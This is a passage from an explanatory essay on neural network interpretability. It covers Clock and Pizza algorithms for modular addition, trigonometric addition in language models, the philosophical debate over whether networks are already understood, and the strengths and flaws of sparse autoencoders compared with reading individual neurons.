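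Unlike the Clock, this method works poorly for numbers that sit opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the center, where all the lines cross, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although 10 + 4 comes to 2 o'clock and 1 + 7 to 8 o'clock. On a circle of 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of a network's circles, it got only 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, each arranged differently and so weak on different pairs, it got 91.4%.

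A small difference in attention had the most effect on which method a network learned. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, which multiplies the two inputs, something attention makes easy. When the researchers fixed the attention to give every token an equal share, the networks tended to learn the Pizza. They also mixed the two designs and found a fairly sharp boundary between the methods, which shifted with the width of the network.

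The networks on both sides of this boundary trained on the same data and got every test sum right, so nobody could have told a Clock from a Pizza from their answers alone.

Many of the networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, met the researchers' strict criterion for arranging the numbers in circles. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later study.

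### Are they really two methods?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since disputed the distinction in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract method. In that method, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that all the sets share. They compare this to two programmers writing the same search procedure with different data structures.

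In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks and found that neurons in the supposed Clocks and Pizzas respond in nearly indistinguishable ways. They also downloaded one of the original Clock networks, and its neurons showed the flat disc of midpoints that was supposed to identify a Pizza. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

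Researchers haven't settled which method the standard network uses. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (October 2026) still explains the standard network by the Clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) shows one reason why the question is hard. Each method's formula accounts for 81% of the variation in artificial scores generated with the other's, so a good fit doesn't show which method a network uses. All the addition networks in this paper scored like Clocks on one of the tests that Zhong and colleagues had proposed, where low scores indicate a Pizza.

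Everyone in this dispute accepts that the networks turn numbers into waves and add them that way. They disagree about the steps in between, and about how much two procedures must differ to count as different algorithms, which Marr's middle level leaves open.

### Wave-like addition in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for such tricks in three language models with six to eight billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Their search addresses a suspicion described in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), that these tricks emerge only in a small network trained on nothing but modular addition. Nobody had trained the three language models specifically to add. On ordinary sums of two numbers below 100, they got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

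All three models represent numbers in a similar way, using a line and several circles. Bigger numbers lie further along the line. Numbers repeat around the circles every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The circle of 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the circle of 10 shows the last digit. A line and a circle together make a spiral, or helix.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on one sum, replaced the activations for the first number with those for a different number, and measured how far the model's scores moved toward the new answer. The shift was 8.34 with real activations, 7.21 with activations calculated from the helix formula, and 3.09 with activations calculated from a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses when it adds.

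Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J then adds the two numbers with a method like the Clock. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the last token, the neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

This explanation is less complete than the one for the small network. There, the formula outperformed the original scores. In GPT-J, formulas for the most important neurons recovered about 75% of the performance that those neurons' real values gave. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and the helix of the sum explained less in Llama than in the other two models. They say that a model may run the Clock alongside other methods. They also cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb rather than a single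 algorithm.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a later study of Llama, found that the model answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. Llama treats August as 8, calculates 6 + 8 = 14 with the same 28 neurons that it uses for other sums, and converts 14 into February in later layers. When the researchers copied the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama answered February. It would have been easy to guess the method wrong, because language models represent the months of the year in a circle, and one would expect Llama to move six steps around it.

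The researchers could also explain some of Llama's mistakes. When it got a question about months wrong, such as what month is twenty months after October, its internal sum was often right (30 in this case), and the error came in converting the sum back into a month. From the wrong answer alone, someone might have concluded that Llama can't add.

### How far the small network's lesson carries

The small network is enough to show that a person can know a network's code, training data and every weight and still not know its method. It also shows that researchers can sometimes recover the method in enough detail to replace the network's scores with a formula.

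Explaining this small network does not prove that researchers could do the same for a large model. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took a great deal of manual work on a network that solved a single task with a single circuit, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. Kimi K3 has about 12 million times as many parameters as their network. The researchers could also run their network on all 12,769 possible inputs, and they knew the right answer to each. No one can test a chatbot on every possible input, and many requests, such as one for a poem about bees, have no single right answer.

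The research also depended on the right mathematics. Earlier researchers had reported that transformers trained to *multiply* modulo a prime number used all frequencies, with no clear structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses a different set of waves, suited to multiplication, and describes such a network as a clock too. Mathematicians worked out the theory of prime numbers and repeating remainders behind these tasks long ago. For most of what a language model does, nobody knows what the equivalent of those waves would be.

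Some networks may have no such short equivalent. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that researchers could not easily compress image recognition networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not understand even the compressed versions. Addition modulo 113 can be written in one line of trigonometry, so we can't infer from the small network whether a network that recognizes thousands of kinds of objects has any short description.

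Researchers don't fully understand even these small networks. McCracken and colleagues found that networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers if they have one layer of neurons and a fixed input code, but only a handful if they have a second layer or learn the embedding table during training. The researchers don't know why either change reduces the number of frequencies.

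## The objection that neural networks are already understood

Guest and colleagues reject the premise of such research, that people can know a network's code and weights and still not understand how it works. In a preprint published in May 2026, they call such claims "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". They compare the claims to mysterianism, the idea that people cannot understand the human mind, and argue that it makes no sense to extend this idea to a mechanism people already know.

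Their argument starts from the fact that people designed and built neural networks. The builders therefore know a network's structure, its purpose, and the mathematical function they want it to approximate, which maps inputs to target outputs.

The argument then turns to the single unit. A neuron does much the same arithmetic as logistic regression, an old statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

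p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/s))

Suppose x is the number of hours a student prepares for an exam, and p is the probability of passing. Then μ is the number of hours that gives a 50% chance, and s controls how gradually the chance rises with more hours. With μ = 3 and s = 1, a student who prepares for five hours has an 88% chance, and one who prepares for one hour has a 12% chance. Some neural networks use this same curve, while others use simpler functions such as max(0, …). Statisticians understand logistic regression, and Guest and her co-authors ask why hundreds or thousands of such units should be any different.

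They concede that "the data compressed or stored" inside the model remains unknown. They compare a network to a database, which stores information without understanding it. They add that all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", behave in ways people can't predict or control, but that experts still understand them.

Alon Zakai (2026), who works in computer science and neuroscience, published a long reply to the preprint on his blog in June. He agrees with it on more points than the tone of his reply suggests, and going through the steps one at a time makes it easier to see where he still disagrees.

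### Earlier forms of the objection

In the 2016 talk *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni objected to a "mysterian" view among researchers, who said they understood little about what networks learn. He found this surprising, because he thought they plainly understood an enormous amount about the networks, and troubling, because if they were right, there would be little reason to hope for understanding later.

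Yarkoni's surprise was fair, but his worry doesn't follow. People may later understand what they don't understand now, and Nanda and colleagues have since worked out how one network does addition, which nobody understood when its training ended. Yarkoni advised researchers to study architectures and algorithms and largely sidestep the question of what information a network contains. According to the 2026 preprint, that information is the part we still don't understand.

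Arlie Coles, a researcher in speech and language AI, wrote *Demystifying AI* (2023) for the conservative magazine The American Mind in response to journalists who had reported that AI developers don't know what they are building. She replied, "We do know what we're building and how it works". She described a neural network as a machine that maps input numbers to target numbers, and a chatbot as "big autocomplete".

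Coles also conceded that networks usually aren't interpretable, by which she meant that nobody is sure what real-world feature each number in the network corresponds to. She did not find this surprising, because if developers decide in advance to use 1,024 multiplications, there is no reason each should match one neat aspect of the problem.

That explains well why the ignorance exists, but it doesn't remove it. Researchers can also understand a network's method without giving every weight a meaning, as they did with the addition network. The word "autocomplete" describes the task, which a network could do in many ways. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of argument the "Re-description Fallacy", because describing a language model as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication can't settle questions about its causal mechanisms.

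### Building a network and knowing its method

Zakai accepts that people know a neural network's task and its arithmetic, the top and bottom of Marr's three levels. He objects that the preprint skips the middle level, the algorithm. Developers who train a network on chess supply examples, but they don't specify whether it should memorize positions or calculate ahead, or how many moves deep it should look.

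Developers write the training code and design the architecture, but the weights come from training, so "we built it" is misleading about them. For this reason, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers typically don't know how their models do a given task. Kästner and Crook (2024) reach much the same conclusion.

People can write every line of a program and still not understand it. The philosopher Kathleen Creel discusses climate models in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). Teams assemble these models from separate programs for the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation. To make the parts work together, programmers add "kludges", local fixes with no theoretical reason behind them. The accumulated fixes can change the model's overall algorithm, so it may not be the tidy one it seems to be.

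This example helps the objectors by showing that neural networks aren't the only software whose makers lose track of how it works. But it weakens the first step of their argument, because the climate modelers designed and built their programs too.

The claim that people know the function a network approximates has a similar gap, because training examples specify the function only at those examples. Suppose a network is trained on just two, that 0 should give 0 and that 1 should give 1. Returning the input fits both examples, and so does squaring it, but for an input of 3 the first method gives 3 and the second gives 9. A language model's targets come from its training text, and there is no formula for the right continuation of a sentence that nobody has written before.

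Even complete knowledge of the function would not supply the method, as the addition network showed.

Zakai illustrates why this matters with an app that helps people count carbohydrates and vitamins. Although everybody knows what the app is for, a person with diabetes would still want to know whether its figures come from a database that experts checked, and whether it accounts for nutrients that interfere with each other's absorption.

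### From one unit to many

A single logistic regression on one input gives a curve that only rises or only falls. It can't describe a medicine that works at medium doses but fails at low and high ones. Two units can. Let the first switch on around a dose of 2 and the second around a dose of 6, with s = 0.5 for both, and subtract the second from the first:

effect = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 2)/0.5)) − 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 6)/0.5))

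The result is 0.02 at a dose of 0, 0.96 at a dose of 4 and 0.02 at a dose of 8, which forms a bump. A network can add up many such bumps to follow practically any curve as closely as you like. This is the idea behind a mathematical result called universal approximation. As Zakai points out, a single neuron or a single layer of neurons can't do this, so the network needs at least one more layer.

The pair of units is no more mysterious than one unit, because a person chose its numbers and knows what they do. So Guest and colleagues are right that adding units doesn't automatically create a mystery. But someone who knew only the logistic formula wouldn't know that this network responds to medium doses, because that depends on the values 2, 6 and 0.5 and on the subtraction. In a large network, training sets the corresponding numbers, and there may be billions of them.

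Zakai adds that a large enough network running in a loop, as it does when a chatbot keeps extending its own text, can in principle carry out any computation that a laptop can. Computer scientists call this property Turing completeness, and logistic regression doesn't have it. He compares the step from one unit to many with physics, where people knew how individual particles behave long before they understood important facts about large collections of them.

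These theorems describe what some network could do. Whether training ever finds more than a small part of the possible algorithms is an open question, as Zakai acknowledges. The theorems are enough to refute the inference from one unit to many, but we need evidence from trained networks to know what those networks do.

That evidence also bears on the preprint's claim that neural networks "can only but provide correlations". The addition network is a counterexample if "correlation" has its ordinary meaning. Its weights were fitted to examples, but the
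result is a trigonometric procedure that correctly adds numbers in sums that were not in the training data. If "correlation" is broad enough to cover that procedure, the claim places little limit on what networks can do.

The question is less settled for language models. Zakai showed a model a scene with a character named Crevyzik, a name that almost certainly appears in no training text, and asked for a one-sentence description. The model described the scene correctly. It might be parsing the sentence and treating the name as a variable, as a computer program would, but researchers don't know the details. Zakai accepts that language models may do little more than statistics over vast amounts of data, but he calls this "one hypothesis among others, not a known fact".

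### Is the missing part data or an algorithm?

Guest and her co-authors support the database comparison with the example of a library. If a library scans its documents and adds a search language, a scholar can study the documents without caring much about the paper or the search software. By analogy, anything still worth learning about a neural network would be in the data it stores.

The difference, according to Zakai, is that people designed the search language and know how it works, while nobody designed the way a neural network retrieves what it has stored. He imagines a chess database that lists positions and who won from each. Its developer adds a hidden feature: when a user asks about an unlisted position, the program looks two moves ahead and reports what it finds. The user can't tell whether an answer came from the records or the calculation.

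Compression makes the same difficulty unavoidable. A network trained on far more text than its weights can hold has to compress it, and it can do so in many ways. Zakai borrows the writer Ted Chiang's example of shrinking a file of a million arithmetic problems and their answers. The best way is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program instead. The calculator reproduces the whole file and also answers problems that weren't in it.

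Zakai concludes from this that "data" and "algorithm" are two equivalent descriptions of what researchers don't know. I think this is right as a reply to the preprint, but a little too quick.

The gap can't be only in the data, because the addition network switched from memorized sums to adding with waves while its training data stayed the same. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of shift as a model replacing "its sprawling collection of memorized examples" with something more compressed.

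*Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) describes a similar case from climate science, in which researchers trained a network to imitate part of a climate model, using examples generated by a physical model. The network was very accurate on test cases, but it could not handle an increase in sea-surface temperature of more than 4 degrees, which was beyond anything in its training. Knowing exactly where the examples came from did not tell the researchers what the network would do in a warmer ocean.

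The preprint's defenders could answer that a method such as adding with waves is part of the "compressed" data. But then "data" would include the algorithm, and the preprint's concession would amount to the claim it set out to refute.

The two words can still refer to different gaps. Someone could know exactly how a model looks up facts without knowing which facts it holds, much as a programmer can fully understand a database system without knowing what a particular hospital has stored in it. Conversely, they could have a list of all the facts and not know how the model finds the right one. Ordinary database software keeps the records apart from the search code, but a neural network uses the same weights to store facts and to find them, so researchers can't study one job and ignore the other. The philosopher Boge draws a related distinction. People may not know in detail how a complex simulation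 or an AI system functions, but he argues that AI adds a further kind of opacity, which concerns what the system has learned.

### Systems that surprise their makers

The preprint's most solid point is that people can understand a system without being able to predict everything it does, and Zakai agrees. One of the preprint's examples is the double pendulum, a pendulum that hangs from another pendulum. Its motion soon becomes impossible to predict because tiny differences at the start grow rapidly, but physicists know its equations, and it would be silly to say that nobody understands it.

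So we need a way to tell ordinary surprise from a lack of understanding. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognize, in general terms, what follows from it without doing the exact calculations.

By this test, physicists understand the double pendulum. Without solving any equations, they can say that friction will eventually bring it to rest, and that two pendulums released from almost the same position will soon move very differently. An engineer who knows a language model's code can also make a few such predictions, such as that every output will be a token from the model's vocabulary. But the engineer can't tell from the code whether the model can add three-digit numbers, or what mistakes it will make if it can't. To find out,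 the engineer has to run the model or study its internals.

Chirimuuta holds that neural networks are not literally black boxes, since their makers know so much about the internal structure, but that how a trained network reaches its answers is often opaque even to them. She cites the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, who made the same observation in 2015. They added that nobody had a suitable benchmark for meaningful understanding of a network, which gives some support to the preprint's complaint that the word is used loosely.

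### What philosophers mean by opacity

Philosophers were discussing this problem before chatbots existed. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) reports that Paul Humphreys realized about thirty years ago that neural networks raised questions familiar from Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result from many random draws. Physicists used those simulations even though they couldn't always follow them in practice.

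In 2009 Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", meaning the elements that matter for knowing about the process. Buijsman and Durán apply this definition to machine learning and find a high degree of opacity, because there are too many weights for anyone to monitor as they change or to inspect easily afterwards.

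The definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" in debates about AI sometimes refers to a property of the system and sometimes to the situation of the people dealing with it. Saying that nobody understands a network yet describes people, but calling the network mysterious seems to describe the network itself.

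Humphreys's definition doesn't settle the dispute over the preprint, because it doesn't specify which elements are relevant. Guest and colleagues could accept it and say that the relevant elements are structure, purpose and target function, while Zakai would add the algorithm.

Creel criticizes Humphreys for suggesting that a process would become transparent if someone could slow it down and examine each step. A person might need longer than a lifetime to check every step, and might still not know how the steps work together. She separates three things that people may want to know:

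- *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program follows. Kludges in a climate model reduce it.
- *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists lacked it when two standard software packages contained errors that nobody noticed until researchers compared their results.
- *Run transparency* is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Telescopes carried by balloons need it because cosmic rays can flip bits in their electronics.

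Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. A researcher with a language model's weights can record a run almost completely. On functional transparency, Creel notes that a machine learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. People wrote the learning algorithm. In all but the smallest networks, she says, someone could trace every neuron's response to an image and still not know why the network classified it correctly. With her distinctions, we can accept nearly everything on the preprint's list of known things and still say precisely what is missing.

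In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), Beisbart calls AI a technology "that humans still struggle to understand fully". He writes that even computer scientists struggle to explain why an application gives a particular output, or why some models do so well on new data. He treats the sources of opacity and how much interpretability we can expect as questions for research.

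### Facts, and the word "understand"

Part of the dispute is only about what "understanding" means, which no experiment could settle. Zakai doesn't consider the preprint's use of the word wrong, but he thinks scientists have other valid uses. Anybody who understands how two billiard balls collide understands a whole table of them in one sense, but in another sense still has more to learn about the table.

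Guest and her co-authors say that "understanding" is not a technical term in these claims, and that people use it to sell AI. That may be true of some marketing, but more careful definitions exist, such as Henk de Regt's. According to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, his account requires a person who claims to understand something in science to be able to give a theory-based explanation of it.

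Other parts of the dispute are about facts, and evidence can settle them. Knowing how one unit works doesn't tell you what many units compute together. In the addition network, there was more left to learn than the content of the training data. Zakai's own example is how many moves ahead a chess program looks, which an opponent either knows or doesn't, whatever we call that knowledge.

### Claims that AI is mysterious in principle

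The preprint's argument is strongest against people who say that nobody could ever understand these systems. Nautilus's *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* raised the possibility in its title. Bayesian Investor's *Neural Networks Are Rather Transparent* (2017), an early blog post against the idea, quotes a passage from the blog Slate Star Codex in which a future prisoner asks why he didn't get parole and is told that "nobody knows and it's impossible to find out even in principle".

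That answer would be false. Anyone with the system's weights could, for example, change the prisoner's age in his file and see whether the decision changes. This would explain at least part of the decision. Zakai thinks experts do not currently understand neural networks, but sees no reason to consider them "an unsolvable mystery".

Creel cites the philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg, who held that no method could make some complex climate models transparent in the sense they cared about. She replies that scientists can often achieve one of her three kinds of transparency even when they can't achieve all three, and that this may be enough for their purpose.

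Chirimuuta argues that there is a trade-off between prediction and understanding. For nearly three decades, researchers who decoded movements from the brain used a simple model in which each neuron has a preferred direction and fires less as the movement turns away from it. Scientists now think the model's assumptions are false, but it was easy to follow. Newer decoders are more accurate but harder to follow. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner agree that neural networks are difficult to understand but deny that there is any fundamental trade-off.

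The preprint also claims that laws bridging Marr's levels are impossible in principle, for engineered systems as well as biological ones. If this claim were about algorithms, the addition network would be a counterexample, since researchers connected its trigonometric method to its weights. Zakai, who quotes the claim, reads it more charitably as a point about thoughts and feelings, which nobody finds by looking at the physics and chemistry of a brain.

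Practical difficulty is a separate matter. The August 2026 paper *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* says that interpreting networks with billions of parameters "remains an unsolved problem", which does not rule out a solution.

Some people reason that because nobody knows how neural networks work, the networks might be conscious. Zakai agrees with the preprint that this doesn't follow, but he notes that a network's unknown algorithm could matter if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, a view he attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Even then, not knowing the algorithm would only be a reason to leave the question open.

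## Which concepts can be read inside a model

In the nine-parameter network, the activation h2 had an obvious meaning, because it was 1 only when both inputs were 1. If every neuron in a language model had such a plain meaning, a researcher could learn a great deal about the model just by reading its activations. For years most researchers believed that few neurons had one, and they developed a separate technique for finding concepts inside a network. In 2026 several groups re-examined the neurons and reported that most of them were readable.

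### Why single neurons looked unreadable

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a very small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons polysemantic when they seem to respond to several unrelated things.

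OpenAI tried to automate the search in 2023. Its model GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2, a much older model, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then predicted, from the explanation alone, how active the neuron would be on each token of some text, and the researchers compared these predictions with the real activations. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), recalls that about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the team's most generous measure. He also recalls that in an Anthropic study from the same year, a person scored neurons from 0 to 14 for how clear their meaning was, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't come up with any hypothesis.

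A neuron can get a low score because it has no simple function or because the explanation was poor. In 2023 most of the field thought the scores in the OpenAI project were low because the neurons had no simple function. Cammarata, who started the project, agreed at the time but has since changed his mind.

### More features than neurons

A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something a person can name. The leading explanation for why neurons were so hard to interpret was superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

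Suppose a layer has only two neurons, but the network needs to keep track of whether a text is about football, is in French, or is about cooking. It could give each of these features a pattern across both neurons:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On paper, these are three arrows pointing 120 degrees apart. A later part of the network can detect a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's pattern and setting negative results to zero. For example, an English text about football produces the activations (1, 0). The dot products are 1 for football and −0.5 for each of the others, so the network detects only football.

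A French text about football produces the sum of two patterns, (0.5, 0.87). Football and French then each score about 0.5, so both register at half strength. A French text about both football and cooking produces (0, 0), so none of the three features registers. The arrangement works as long as the features seldom occur together. Most concepts are rare, since few passages mention any particular bridge or disease.

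Neither neuron in this example has a meaning of its own. Neuron 2 is positive for French and negative for cooking, which would baffle a researcher who studied it alone. A list of several thousand activations can hold many times that number of patterns that barely interfere with one another. Neuroscientists proposed a similar scheme for the brain in the 1990s, when Olshausen and Field used it to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images.

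*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes superposition, a property of a whole layer, from polysemanticity, a property of a single neuron. A neuron can become polysemantic by accident, and even a network with random weights may contain such neurons. A polysemantic neuron is therefore only weak evidence that the network learned to pack features together.

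### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is real, researchers need to recover the three patterns in the table from the two columns of activations, without knowing in advance what the patterns are or how many exist. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. Researchers train it on activations they have recorded from the language model. Its job is to rewrite each list of activations as a short selection from a long dictionary of features, and then to rebuild the original list from that selection:

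f = max(0, W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … )

Here x is the list of activations, and f lists the strength of every feature in the dictionary. The first line, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature is present. The second line, the decoder, adds up the patterns of the active features to produce the reconstruction x̂. W_enc and W_dec are grids of parameters, and the columns of W_dec are the features' patterns. b_pre and b_enc are biases.

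The loss has two parts. The reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the strengths in f multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. Without this penalty, an autoencoder with a long enough dictionary could copy the activations through without separating anything. Because the penalty makes each active feature add to the loss, training favors reconstructions that use few features.

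The penalty also pushes the strengths below their true values. The French football text had activations of (0.5, 0.87). If the autoencoder has already found the three correct patterns and gives football and French their true strength of 1 each, it rebuilds these activations perfectly. With λ = 0.5, the loss is then 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. If it gives them a strength of only 0.5 each, the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), the squared error is 0.25 and the loss is 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Training minimizes the loss, so it will lead to the wrong strengths.

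Suppose the dictionary has a fourth entry, "French football", with the pattern (0.5, 0.87). Using only this feature, at strength 1, gives zero error and an even lower loss of 0.5. If French football texts are common enough, the autoencoder will learn this merged feature, although we built the example with only three features. A smaller λ would shrink the first distortion but not remove this one, since one active feature always adds less to the loss than two.

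Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths. Heap and colleagues, for example, allowed 32 active features at a time from a dictionary 64 times as long as the list of activations. The merged feature would still have an advantage because it takes up one of the 32 places instead of two.

### The features of 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and extracted more than 4,000 features. Many were easy to name, such as features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The features were much easier to interpret than the neurons, whose median interpretability score was 0 out of 14.

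In May 2024 Anthropic reported the same kind of result for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models at the time, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. The Golden Gate Bridge pattern that Anthropic strengthened came from one of these dictionaries. Changing a feature and watching the output is a better test than reading passages, because it shows that the feature has some effect on what the model writes.

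Anthropic also found gaps in the dictionaries. Claude could name every borough of London, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The model must have stored the rest in some way that the autoencoder missed, so a concept's absence from the dictionary doesn't show that the model lacks it.

Sparse autoencoders nevertheless became so popular that some newcomers thought they were all there was to interpretability. They also took a lot of computing power to produce. One public collection, which Google DeepMind made for its Gemma models, took more than 20% as much as training GPT-3.

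### What the dictionaries got wrong

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs a model's activations exactly, and the error affects the model's predictions. In June 2024 OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions got worse, to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features had failed to capture what GPT-4 gained from the other nine tenths.

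*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this error first among the drawbacks of learned dictionaries, because nobody can interpret it. Another drawback is splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one feature into several narrower ones. In a related fault, absorption, a feature for words that start with S might not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already covers it. The label "words that start with S" would then look right on most examples but fail on some for no visible reason.

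In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, published negative results on sparse autoencoders. The team had tested whether a sparse autoencoder's features could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one weight per activation from labeled examples, did this better, especially on kinds of requests absent from the training examples. The team lowered the priority of further research on sparse autoencoders. In the same year, a Stanford group that included Arora, Wu and Chris Potts built AxBench, a benchmark on which even simple methods of steering a model's output beat sparse autoencoders.

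These comparisons show that the features were not the best tool for certain jobs. Heap and colleagues asked whether the features came from anything the model had learned. They replaced the trained weights of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the real and the randomized models. Another language model labeled 100 features per autoencoder, and they tested whether the labels helped that model pick out the tokens on which each feature was active.

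In the larger models, labels from random networks, which had learned nothing, were often about as accurate as labels from trained ones. A control network that received fresh random noise in place of each token scored near chance, so the test itself was working.

The scores missed a difference between the features of the random and trained networks. Features in the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while those in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect from more abstract concepts. A feature for the single word "bridge" is easy to label, and even an untrained network can have one because the word is already in the input. Heap and colleagues suggest that random weights may simply preserve structure that was already in the text, but they leave the cause open. They recommend that researchers always run the same test on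 a random network before drawing conclusions from a high score.

### Back to the neurons

Arora and colleagues found that earlier studies had compared sparse autoencoders with the wrong set of numbers. After attention, each layer of a transformer multiplies a token's list of numbers into a longer list with one entry per neuron, applies the neurons' simple function, and multiplies the result back down to the original length. Earlier studies used the numbers after this last multiplication, which blends the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations from just before it.

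They tested this on grammar. Given "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". The nearest noun can point to the wrong verb when the subject is singular, as in "The secretary near the cars". The researchers looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that preserved this preference while they held every other unit in the chosen part of the model at its average value. When they used the activations from before the blending, they needed about 100 times fewer units. When they also used a better method to rank the neurons by importance, about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the preference, and sparse autoencoders no longer had an advantage.

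This result is about how few neurons a task needs, not whether a person can say what each of them does. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, addressed that second question in an October 2026 essay. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

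A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Most recent language models use neurons that calculate two weighted sums, a gate g and a second sum u, and multiply them:

activation = g / (1 + e^(−g)) × u

If g = 2 and u = −3, the activation is −5.3. If g = −4 and u = −3, it is only 0.2, because a negative gate nearly shuts the neuron off. The gate mostly determines whether the neuron has an effect, and u determines the direction of that effect. Strong positive and strong negative activations have opposite effects on the rest of the network, so they can serve different functions, and Cammarata counts them separately.

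### The case against superposition

In his essay, Cammarata also disputes the old evidence for superposition, some of which he produced. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated neurons for dogs. They thought the network stored the car feature there so that later neurons could read it back out. In our football example, reading it out corresponds to the later part of the network taking dot products. Cammarata now says that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. He also holds that the neuron that responded to cats and cars detected a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

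He also tested superposition, the idea that networks fold unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons. He trained improved versions of InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. If superposition were right, the small networks should have been full of neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. Instead, they had coarser concepts. One neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the bigger networks several neurons divided the kinds between them. The improvements were ordinary changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn. With them, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

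Some neurons in language models still respond to a mixture of things. Cammarata proposes that this happens because neurons gradually respond to more things during training, a process he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later responded to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the trained neuron could easily conclude that it responded to unrelated things.

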